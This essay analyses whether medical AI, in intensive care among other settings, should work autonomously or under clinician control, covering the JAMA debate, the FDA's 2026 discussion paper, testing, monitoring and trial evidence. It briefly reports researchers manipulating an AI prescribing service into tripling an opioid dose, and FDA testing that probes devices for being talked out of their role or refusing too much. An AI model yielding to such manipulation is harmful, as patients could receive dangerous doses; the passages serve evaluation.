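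The essay starts from five cognitive tasks at which its authors believe LLMs already rival or surpass physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists them:

- gathering information from patients
- diagnosing conditions
- selecting tests to pin down a diagnosis, within a budget
- recommending treatments
- managing chronic diseases, at least diabetes, osteoarthritis, breast cancer and high blood lipids

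The paper's most contested claim is that once AI alone is consistently better at a task than humans alone, adding a human makes the result worse than leaving the AI to work by itself. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a review of 52 clinical studies. Emanuel explained to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that physicians who correct a system that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors as well as remove them, and that the better the system, the more likely an override is to be a mistake.

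A short formula makes the reasoning exact. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the physician puts right, and f the share of its right answers that the physician spoils. Review by the physician improves the results only if

(1 − a) × c > a × f.

Suppose the physician corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, review reduces total errors as long as the physician overrides fewer than one in eight correct answers. If the AI is right in 99.9% of cases, review adds errors once the physician overrides more than about one in 2,000 correct answers, and few people could work that precisely. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and stopping one fatal dose may be worth many harmless overrides.

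The paper gives two reasons to expect poor corrections from physicians. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept algorithmic advice too readily, which makes review less useful because a physician who accepts everything catches no errors.

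The other reason is deskilling. Physicians' skills would decline as AI improves, so the gap between them would widen from both sides. The paper cites early evidence from endoscopists and compares medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers.

The AMA worries about the same loss of skill and concludes that the profession must protect its expertise. Emanuel partly agrees. He told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI when a power failure or cyberattack takes computers offline. Those doctors would get even less practice under full autonomy. The deskilling argument therefore supports autonomous AI only if hospitals find another way to keep their backup staff competent.

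Emanuel and Baker-Butler forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They forecast only that it will be ready for use, because regulation, liability and payment remain unsettled. They exclude work that current robots cannot do alone, such as surgery and childbirth. They acknowledge studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, for example in recognizing intermittent atrial fibrillation. In September they restated the forecast for the news site STAT under the title *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

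Access to care is another argument for autonomy, and it would hold even if AI were somewhat worse than a good physician. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who recently joined an AI company writes that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care at all. The physician would start with birth control refills and cold sore treatment. The most ambitious example is heart failure, for which the US government is seeking proposals for AI that would manage the disease independently. Only 1% of heart failure patients receive the recommended combination of drugs, and more than half die within five years.

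According to the same article, researchers manipulated an AI prescribing service into tripling an opioid dose. In the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, an internist in Gurgaon, draws a different lesson from scarcity, arguing that India must avoid a system in which people who cannot afford a doctor get only AI.

### Commercial interests

Two of the four *JAMA* authors could profit if hospitals and regulators accept their argument. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, his son Neal's company. Neal has written that he and his colleagues founded Curai to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. For now, Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, so being allowed to work without physicians could presumably cut its costs. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious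 About AI*, an essay Vinod Khosla wrote with another co-author, discloses his investment and calls for experiments with "models that put AI in control".

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, told critics of these interests that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal by someone without conflicts, provided the journal applied the same rule to drugs and devices. He thought the essay's central claim was entirely possible but saw little use in arguing about the future.

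Prasad is right that an investor's claim can be true. But people who write opinion pieces choose which studies to cite, and readers have no protocol to check those choices against, so a writer's financial interest is a reason to look for contrary studies. The same caution applies to the AMA, which represents physicians, whose work and income are at stake. Parsons and Rodman wrote the *Annals* piece. Parsons reports no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

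### Simulated patients and prepared cases

Whyte objects mainly to the *JAMA* essay's evidence. According to TecnoAndroid, he complained that many of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some did not support the thesis. He also pointed to research from February 2026 in which most patients did not communicate with LLMs well enough to benefit from the information the models could provide. The cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar point about simulations and called the argument "unproven".

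Emanuel concedes that researchers have done only a few studies in real clinical situations. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, which discourages such studies. He adds that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast covers the next four. This is a fair defense of the forecast but a weaker defense of the claim that AI is already better, which needs evidence from patients now.

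Researchers can gather some of that evidence without letting AI treat anyone, by running a model alongside physicians and comparing their answers later. In one such comparison, described in the Hindustan Times article *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, Brodeur and colleagues gave an OpenAI model notes from 76 real emergency cases. The model reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians.

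Tests on real cases can still overstate a model's ability if a human has prepared the cases. A commenter on Prasad's post argued that in every study where AI beat physicians, the case was "complete, consistent, and true" because an expert had assembled and checked it. Actual records contain old errors that one physician after another has copied. The commenter had seen a record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

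This objection also suggests another possible explanation for the finding that physicians add nothing. A physician can't correct mistakes in a case file that has none, but at the bedside might notice that the patient does not match the record. The commenter overstates the point with "every study", since the Boston physicians and the model worked from ordinary triage notes, though a nurse had still examined those patients and chosen what to write down. The objection is strongest against an AI that would run a whole consultation, and weaker against one that adjusts a drug according to direct measurements.

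Better answers may not make patients healthier. Drawing on decades of work on the quality of hospital care, Ranji warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doctors can improve on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, without improving outcomes. His example is a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Because the trial tested software that supported clinicians, it casts at least as much doubt on level 2 as on autonomous AI.

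*AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026), an internist's article in The Blaze, objects that none of the cited studies was a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points. That standard is too strict, because patients would usually know whether a person or a machine was treating them. A reasonable demand would be a randomized trial that counts deaths, complications and hospital admissions.

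### Wachter and the doorman

*A Giant Leap*, a book by Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, helped prompt the *JAMA* essay. Emanuel read the book about a year before the essay and began to ask what would remain for physicians if AI took over. Wachter ranks medical uses of AI by feasibility and risk, and his book places diagnosis among the risky and difficult ones.

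According to TecnoAndroid, Wachter concedes the *JAMA* article's important point that humans and machines can work well together but that the human sometimes spoils the result. He insists, though, that people remain irreplaceable for tasks such as telling a patient about a grave prognosis or guiding someone toward the best choice. He calls the belief that they can be replaced the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to eliminate doormen, but doormen also accept packages, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them.

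The doorman analogy is a good argument against reducing a physician to a producer of diagnoses, but a much weaker one for keeping a human in the loop. An automatic door opens without a doorman's approval, and AI could likewise make the diagnosis alone while a physician comforts patients. Prasad adds that a specialist need not do the comforting. He guesses that end-of-life conversations take up about 5% of an oncologist's week, and he thinks a nurse or a general doctor could often have them.

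Luxury buildings are also an awkward example for defending clinician control, since most people live without a doorman. TecnoAndroid describes a similar division in Wachter's own book, with algorithms and clinicians sharing the work in high-end medicine while most patients get only algorithms.

### The two positions in the four levels

Neither side uses the four teaming levels, so the table translates their arguments into them.

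| ICU task | Panel's level | Clinician control | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 4, if a clinician decides how to respond | 4 |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 3 | 3, or 4 where AI runs the whole visit |
| Analyzing medical data | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 2 | 4 in some workflows |
| Diagnostic decision-making | 2 | 2 for the AMA; up to 3 for Parsons and Rodman | 4 in some workflows |
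| Interacting with patients | 1 | 1 for difficult decisions, 2 for information | 4 for taking a history, 1 for grave news |

Clinician control changes the panel's levels very little. Documentation can stay at level 3, and Southwick reports that 81% of physicians in a March 2026 AMA survey already used AI for documentation and other work. Diagnosis could rise to level 3 under Parsons and Rodman's argument, because they do not base the clinician's role on diagnostic skill. Prescribing would stay at level 2. The AMA expects patients to use AI before, during and between appointments, with physicians helping them interpret what they learn, so some patient contact would move from level 1 to level 2.

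The *JAMA* article proposes moving diagnosis and prescribing straight from level 2 to level 4. It denies that human input adds reliability once AI is clearly better, so level 3 would be a brief stage at most. Bienefeld and colleagues suggested moving to level 4 for opaque systems, and the *JAMA* article extends that suggestion to systems that clinicians can understand.

Parsons and Rodman fit the scale badly for a different reason. They would require a person for treatment decisions even if the AI were more reliable alone. Level 2 matches the arrangement they want, but its definition does not include their reason for wanting it.

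The move to level 4 is also harder to apply in an ICU than it appears in the table. Many ICU patients are sedated or on a ventilator and cannot describe their symptoms. None of the six ICU tasks corresponds to managing a chronic disease over months.

For some treatments, clinicians and AI could probably share the work. Gupta describes UpDoc, a system the FDA cleared in 2025 that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the target and the limits, and the software chooses doses within them. A clinician still weighs the risks, as Parsons and Rodman want, but nobody has to approve each dose.

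### The factual questions between them

No trial can settle who ought to answer for a treatment, so part of the case for clinician control would survive even a complete victory for AI on accuracy. Much of the remaining dispute depends on facts that researchers could establish:

- Does a physician still make a superior AI worse when the record is incomplete or wrong, and the physician can examine the patient?
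- Can physicians learn to override AI rarely enough, and in the right cases, to improve its results?
- Do better diagnoses and closer adherence to guidelines lead to fewer deaths and complications?
- Can an AI system get the relevant facts and preferences from a patient who is frightened, confused or very ill?
- How quickly do physicians lose skill when AI does the work, and can regular practice without AI prevent the loss?
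- Do clinicians who must answer for the outcome choose better treatments, or only more defensive ones?

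## The case for setting the level system by system

Most of those questions have no general answer. Products may differ in whether they stay accurate when the record contains old errors, and physicians may improve the results of one version but worsen those of the next. Under a third position, a hospital would therefore assign a level to a specific system for a specific use, rather than to a task. It would base the level on test results and lower it if later results were worse. On the same ward, software that adjusts insulin might be at level 4 while software that chooses antibiotics is at level 2, although both prescribe.

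Hospitals already decide separately for each trainee how much supervision to require. A senior physician watches a resident place a central line, a catheter in a large vein, several times before deciding whether that resident may do it unsupervised.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard Medical School, and Eric Topol applied the idea to software in *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*, a 2025 article in *The Lancet*. In *Radiology*, they also argued for separating the roles of humans and AI instead of having both work on every case. AI could, for example, report some X-rays by itself and leave the others to radiologists. A single product would then be at level 4 for one group of patients, while the rest of the task stayed at level 1.

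Emanuel and Wachter disagree about how much of medicine AI can take over, but their 2026 *JAMA* paper with Bergman proposes a licensure framework for AI. The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, cites that framework and is the most detailed version of this position so far.

### What the FDA published

The 30-page paper asks manufacturers, clinicians, researchers and the public 26 questions, which they had until October 19 to answer. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lawyers and consultants disagree on this. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing procedures and that only the monitoring might need new authority.

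Formal rules may take years. In 2019 the FDA published a similar paper on AI-enabled devices in general. An action plan followed in 2021 and the key guidance only years after that, according to the law firm Covington's alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime the agency made policy through individual decisions, as it is doing now. It has cleared UpDoc, the insulin software. It has also given "breakthrough" status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That status speeds up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

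The FDA reviews a product for a stated use, whereas a teaming level describes how a hospital works with it. FDA authorization would therefore set an upper limit on the level. A hospital could still require a physician to approve every dose from a device that the FDA had authorized to act alone. Some software, possibly including many documentation tools, falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the hospital would have to organize the testing itself.

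### The two axes

The FDA proposes to rate each function of a device on two axes. One describes how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs an action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis rates the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the device only provides information. Autonomously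 prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

A simple formula shows what the axes cover. The harm to expect from each use of a device is roughly

e × u × h,

where e is how often the device is wrong, u is the share of its errors that nobody stops in time, and h is the harm that such an error does. More independence means fewer chances for a person to step in, so the first axis stands in for u. The second stands in for h. Neither axis measures e, which has to come from testing.

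Manufacturers cannot lower a rating with wording alone. In the FDA's view, a chatbot that tells a patient to change a dose is no less directive if it adds "talk to your doctor." Functions that address patients may rate higher on the second axis because patients often can't tell when an output is wrong. The agency also counts harm from too much care as well as too little, so a triage tool that sends everyone to the emergency department fails too.

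The table places three of the six ICU tasks on the axes. The tools are hypothetical, and their positions are inferred from the FDA's examples.

| ICU task and panel's level | What the tool does | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data (4) | Shows a sepsis risk score | Information | Severe if the score is too low |
| Monitoring patient data (4) | Tells the nurse to call a physician at once | Directs an action | Severe if it stays silent, usually limited if it is a false alarm |
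| Diagnostic decision-making (2) | Lists possible causes of a fever | Information | Moderate |
| Diagnostic decision-making (2) | Names pneumonia and urges treatment | Directs an action | Severe |
| Prescribing medication or treatment (2) | Suggests a laxative for a patient on opioids | Directs an action | Limited |
| Prescribing medication or treatment (2) | Raises the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure | Acts autonomously | Severe |

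Prescribing tools are spread across much of the grid, although the 2024 panel gave prescribing a single level. The panel put monitoring at the highest level, Level 4, yet neither monitoring tool in the table takes any action, because staff decide how to respond. A hospital needs to know both who watches the patient, which Level 4 describes, and how directly an output leads to treatment, which the FDA's first axis describes.

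### Other recent scales

Several other scales have appeared since researchers designed the ICU study, and each uses a different criterion to sort systems. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* has four levels. L0 tools provide information, L1 tools rework or combine it (in a summary, for instance), L2 tools support decisions, and L3 is for supervised agents. The paper matches existing benchmarks to these levels so that nobody cites an exam score as evidence that an agent can safely prepare orders.

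The AMA's categories belong to the code set that US physicians use for billing, and they describe the work software does for the physician. Assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyzes or measures it, and autonomous software interprets it and reaches a conclusion without a physician. The term "autonomous" can mislead, because at the lowest of its three sublevels the software only offers options, and a physician has to act before anything happens. A product can therefore be classed as autonomous for billing and still work at level 2 or 3 in the ICU.

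| Scale | What it sorts | What it records that the four levels do not |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) | LLM tools, from information to supervised agents | The kind of output, and so which tests are relevant |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) | Agents, by what an organization allows them to do | Permission apart from ability, and whether people can undo an action |
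| AMA billing categories | Software, by the work it does for the physician | What a payer is paying for |
| FDA axes (2026) | Functions of a device | The harm from a wrong output |

Unlike L0 to L3, the billing categories and the FDA's axes, the four teaming levels take into account whether human input makes the system more reliable. The answer separates level 3 from level 4, and a hospital cannot infer it from the kind of product it has bought.

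### Testing software as medicine tests clinicians

The FDA is considering competency assessment as a way to measure how often a device is wrong. Nobody can test an LLM on every possible input, and medicine has long had the same problem in evaluating clinicians. The discussion paper, as quoted by Mondaq, states that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Instead, examiners sample a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, then supervisors watch the doctor work.

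For software, the first stage would be benchmarking, which means large numbers of tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

- Safety covers recognizing emergencies in time, staying within the intended role and admitting uncertainty. Testers try to manipulate the device into leaving its role, but a device that refuses too much also fails.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation (such as adjusting a dose to the patient's weight and kidney function) and communication.
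- Generalizability covers whether the answer stays the same when testers repeat or rephrase a question, and whether the device works equally well for different groups of patients, dialects and levels of literacy.
- For agents, testers also check planning, the handling of errors from connected tools, and whether the agent stops for a person before it does something irreversible.

Testers would examine the finished product with its instructions and safeguards, because testing only the underlying model reveals too little about what users will get. They would set the pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would allow an LLM as a grader on the same condition. Innolitics favors this because experts could grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and let a model trained on their judgments grade the rest. But models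 trained on similar text may share the same gaps, and a grader that lacks information about a drug interaction will pass a device that misses it. Human checks on a random sample would catch some of these errors.

The second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, which become more rigorous and expose patients more as they go on:

1. Testers run the device on the data of past patients.
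2. In shadow deployment, the device runs during actual care, but the staff treating the patient do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. Shadow deployment is particularly useful for an ICU because the software receives the record as it is, with old errors and missing values. That answers much of the complaint that AI outperforms physicians only on cases an expert has cleaned up. But because nobody sees the output, shadow deployment can't show how physicians would react to it.

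The number of cases needed depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a prescribing tool makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 orders. If the true rate were e, the chance of seeing no dangerous errors in n independent cases would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/e, so the hospital needs about 3,000 orders in a row without a dangerous error. To show the same for patients on dialysis, it needs about 3,000 orders from that group alone. Few ICUs could collect this many before the supplier replaced the model. Hospitals would have to pool their cases or accept more uncertainty about rare errors than about common ones. The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes.

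It also has to choose a standard of comparison. For output with no single right answer, the FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The second is a far lower standard than the near-perfect reliability that Bienefeld and colleagues' flowchart requires for level 4. A device could pass the FDA's test by matching the median clinician and still be unsuitable for unsupervised work, particularly in a specialized unit whose physicians are better than the median.

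Pass marks normally follow from a specification of what the device should do. Lenz finds that the FDA has not explained how a manufacturer should write one for a product whose outputs vary and whose behavior may keep changing.

### What a medical exam takes for granted

An exam can justify licensing a physician for work it doesn't test because, in people, the abilities it tests go together with the abilities needed in daily work. A candidate who can explain how kidney failure affects drug doses can almost certainly also count, remember what the patient said five minutes ago, and notice that the chart belongs to someone else. Examiners don't test these abilities because adults who get through medical school nearly always have them.

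An LLM may have an excellent command of pharmacology and still give a different answer when a nurse rewords the question. The early history of these models is a reason for caution about exam scores. Digital Health Insights recalls that a version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, and that three years later clinicians are in no danger of losing their jobs. Exam scores may also overstate a model's knowledge, because public exam questions can end up in its training text. The FDA acknowledges this contamination problem, and notes that public benchmarks can also become too easy to separate good systems from better ones and may not represent real patients.

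The agency's list of ten elements partly answers the objection. It includes several things no medical board would examine, such as whether the system gives the same answer twice or drops its professional role when a user pleads. But testers can only test for weaknesses they have thought of. A resident with an unexpected gap has a supervisor nearby for years and treats a limited number of patients, whereas every copy of a software version has the same gap, and hospitals may install that version everywhere within weeks.

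So a passing score justifies less for a model than for a person. It supports using the model for tasks that resemble the test, and a hospital that wants to use it for another task should test it again. The comparison with clinicians is still useful for the later stages, where a supervisor watches the candidate work and gradually adds responsibilities.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterward. It mentions that manufacturers could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. It also asks whether other software could do part of this supervision, and how a manufacturer should notice and handle changes the model's developer makes.

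Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. A study before release covers one version and one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw. This is a strong argument for a product that changes often. Innolitics also has a commercial interest in the exchange, since its clients would pay less before their first sale, and it has campaigned for it since 2024. Lenz doubts that the exchange will happen on a large scale. FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

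A more basic weakness is that monitoring finds a harmful error only after the device has made it. Suppose clinicians review a random 5% of a device's outputs and recognize every serious error they see. On average, the device will have made 20 serious errors by the time they find the first one. A larger sample shortens the delay but takes up more of the staff time that the software was supposed to save.

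Detecting harm by counting deaths takes even longer. Suppose 15% of patients in an ICU die, and a faulty device raises this to 16%. Researchers would need about 20,000 patients with the device and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An ICU that admits 1,000 patients a year would take about 40 years to reach that total, so its staff could not realistically detect the difference on their own.

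How much this matters depends on the device's position on the second axis. Learning from use is acceptable for a tool that drafts letters, because the physician can correct a bad one. If a tool starts clot-dissolving drugs, its first error may kill someone, so the hospital should find such errors in shadow deployment. The exchange the FDA describes is therefore reasonable for functions whose errors have limited consequences, but hard to defend when the consequences are severe.

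Monitoring also protects patients only if somebody has to act on the results. A hospital should write down in advance what results would lower a system's level. For example, reviewers might check 200 of a tool's progress notes a month, and the tool would drop from level 3 to level 2 if they found more than two omissions that could have changed treatment. Without such a rule, staff who have come to depend on a tool will tend to excuse each bad month.

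### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to the word "competency" because it suggests human-like, general ability. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead, such as gathering information, identifying suitable treatments or recognizing when a case needs a human. In practice, the FDA's ten elements include much the same things, but the two approaches differ in what a company may conclude from a good result. The Chamber's narrower reading is the better basis for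 a teaming level because it ties the evidence to a use.

The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication, although patients use both. The FDA is cautious because patients often cannot recognize a wrong answer. Basing the rating on whether a qualified person sees the output before anyone acts on it would account for both points.

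The Chamber supports the idea of the axes but finds the line between informing and directing too vague, because two manufacturers could rate the same product differently. For example, "probable pneumonia" in a progress note states a conclusion but, for most physicians, also implies an antibiotic. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, but it fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories. It also does not want a device's position on the grid to decide its legal class. Covington notes that the FDA has not yet explained how the grid relates to the three existing classes, or how much testing each part of the grid would require. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, who would have to pay for that testing.

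Companies and clinicians were already divided over the FDA's powers after an agency advisory meeting in November 2024, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' association, argued that the agency had the tools it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated procedures. In another earlier consultation, MedTech Dive reports, AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements after release and preferred a risk-based approach built on existing quality rules. That position fits poorly with the FDA's new idea, because patients would lose protection at both stages if manufacturers could do less testing before release and had no firm duty to monitor afterward.

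### After the comment period

The FDA has not turned the discussion paper into guidance, but other parts of the US government have taken up its ideas. On November 13, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programs, published a nonbinding roadmap for AI in health care. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that CMS wants to work with the FDA on a faster approval process around a "novel competency-based approach".

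CMS adds its own standard, "better than today", under which AI would have to improve on existing, imperfect care. This is sensible where patients currently get no care or poor care, but whether a tool meets the standard depends on the hospital. A tool that improves on the care given on a night shift without an intensive care specialist may be worse than the care in a unit that has one. The comparison also has to be fair. CMS cites a study in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases correctly and practicing physicians about 20%. The physicians were not allowed to look anything up, so their score is weak evidence of how they perform on a ward.

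Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the health committee, has released a discussion draft called the PATIENT AI Act. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the draft would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and would settle which products fall under the FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology. Rolling review would suit levels that depend on a software version, since each new version could be tested when it appears. The committee is taking comments until December 1.

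### Whether expert panels can still set levels

Bienefeld and colleagues expected experts to still have questions to vote on even if testing decides the level, and they recommended asking a panel the same questions regularly. The two later efforts in intensive care did not do this. Cecconi's panel made general recommendations for introducing AI and did not assign levels to tasks. Devanand and colleagues' three tiers are closer to such levels, but they rank risk and do not divide the work between people and software.

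A new survey would still be worthwhile if it left performance to the tests and asked the panel what a system must achieve to qualify for a given level. Tests can show that a sepsis alarm misses 4% of cases and gives ten false alarms a day, but whether that is acceptable, or whether a ward should tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer cases, is a value judgment. In 2024 the experts mixed such judgments with judgments of performance, and they had no measurements in front of them.

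Patients should be on that panel, since they bear the consequences and had no vote the first time. Many people in an ICU are too ill to take part, but former patients and relatives could. There would need to be enough of them to affect the result, and the organizers should publish their votes separately from those of physicians, nurses, data scientists and managers, because the panel could reach 80% agreement even if every patient disagreed.

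The panelists would also need to vote on named systems. The 2024 panel had only a general definition of AI, so some members may have pictured a simple alarm and others something close to a robot physician. A usable description would give the model version, its standing instructions, the records and tools it can access, the actions it can take and the type of ward it is used in. For example, "AI for prescribing" would become "version 3 of this product, which drafts antibiotic orders for adults in a surgical ICU and cannot submit them."

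Every panelist should then see the same test results, produced by someone other than the manufacturer. These should include error counts by severity, clinicians' results on the same cases, and the groups of patients for whom the system did worse. If panelists see the results before setting thresholds, they may choose a threshold that a product they like happens to meet. To avoid this, they could set the thresholds in the first round, see the results in the second, and change a threshold after that only with a written reason.

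The organizers should report how many people answered each question and whether one changed vote would reverse the result. On a panel of 60, one vote would move the total by less than two percentage points.

Finally, each level needs an expiry date. A hospital might set a level for 12 months and end it earlier if the supplier changes the product or if monitoring shows that the agreed limit has been crossed. The panel should also decide what happens when a level ends. The tool could fall back to level 2 until it has passed the tests again, or to level 1 if physicians cannot judge its output. The thresholds can last longer than the levels because opinions about acceptable harm change more slowly than software. A panel could therefore meet every year or two.

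Even this is more work than most hospitals can do alone. A large hospital may use dozens of AI tools, and a small one may have nobody who can run a shadow deployment. The FDA is considering common benchmarks for all products, which would spare hospitals from repeating the basic tests. Hospitals would still have to check how a system handles their own records and patients, and a small hospital that cannot do this has good reason to keep its tools at a lower level than a university hospital does.

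## Whether a clinician with a model does better than the model alone

A hospital that keeps a tool at level 2 or 3 spends a clinician's time on every case and expects better decisions in return. Researchers can test whether this happens by comparing how clinicians alone, the model alone, and clinicians using the model perform on the same cases.

Most researchers have studied whether clinicians do better with the model than without it, which shows whether the model is a useful assistant. But the choice between level 3 and level 4 depends on whether clinicians with the model also do better than the model alone, that is, whether their review is a useful safeguard.

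### The break-even calculation

The quantities in the formula for the *JAMA* argument also give the accuracy of the pair. Let p be the probability that the model is right, o the probability that the clinician wrongly overrides a right answer, and r the probability that the clinician corrects a wrong one. The pair is then right with probability

A = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)r.

A is greater than p, so that review helps, under the same condition as before:

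(1 − p)r > p × o.

In an invented example, a clinician overrides 10% of the model's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (o = 0.10, r = 0.40).

| Model alone (p) | Right answers the clinician keeps | Wrong answers the clinician corrects | Clinician with model (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 12% | 75% |
| 92% | 82.8% | 3.2% | 86% |

The clinician behaves the same way in both rows, but review adds five points to the weaker model and subtracts six from the stronger one. Review changes from helping to hurting at p = r / (r + o), which is 80% here.

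If this clinician would be right in 72% of cases without AI, the clinician working with the stronger model is 14 points better than the clinician alone and six points worse than the model alone. Supporters of clinician control and supporters of model autonomy can therefore both cite this result accurately, the former by comparing the pair with the clinician and the latter by comparing it with the model.

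The two rates can change with the model. If a model is 92% accurate and a clinician corrects 40% of its errors, the clinician can override up to about 3.5% of its right answers without doing worse than the model alone. Practice with a good model might bring the override rate down that far. But the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to notice, and if the clinician corrects only 10% of them, the limit falls to about 0.9%.

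The effect of review on patients also depends on how harmful the errors are. Suppose each model error the clinician corrects would have done five times as much harm as each error the clinician introduces. In the second row, the corrections then prevent 3.2 × 5 = 16 units of harm per 100 cases, and the introduced errors cause 9.2. Review makes patients safer even though accuracy drops from 92% to 86%. An experiment that measures only accuracy would not detect this benefit.

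### Early trials with GPT-4

The best-known result is now old, dating from late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual reference works or with the reference works alone. The six cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

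Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The 92% score comes from three runs through six cases, or 18 answers. It measures the quality of a written analysis, not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. A physician with an hour for up to six cases may answer parts of the form only briefly, while a model can fill in every field. The "GPT-4 alone" result also included help from people who knew how to use the model, because the researchers refined its instructions through repeated testing. The physicians wrote their own instructions, and eight of the 50 had never used an LLM.

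Those differences might explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4. The physicians might also have held on to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

GPT-4 helped physicians more when they had to decide what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians and five written cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than those with conventional resources. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, report that GPT-4 alone scored about the same on these cases as physicians using it. The medians were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians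 with conventional resources.

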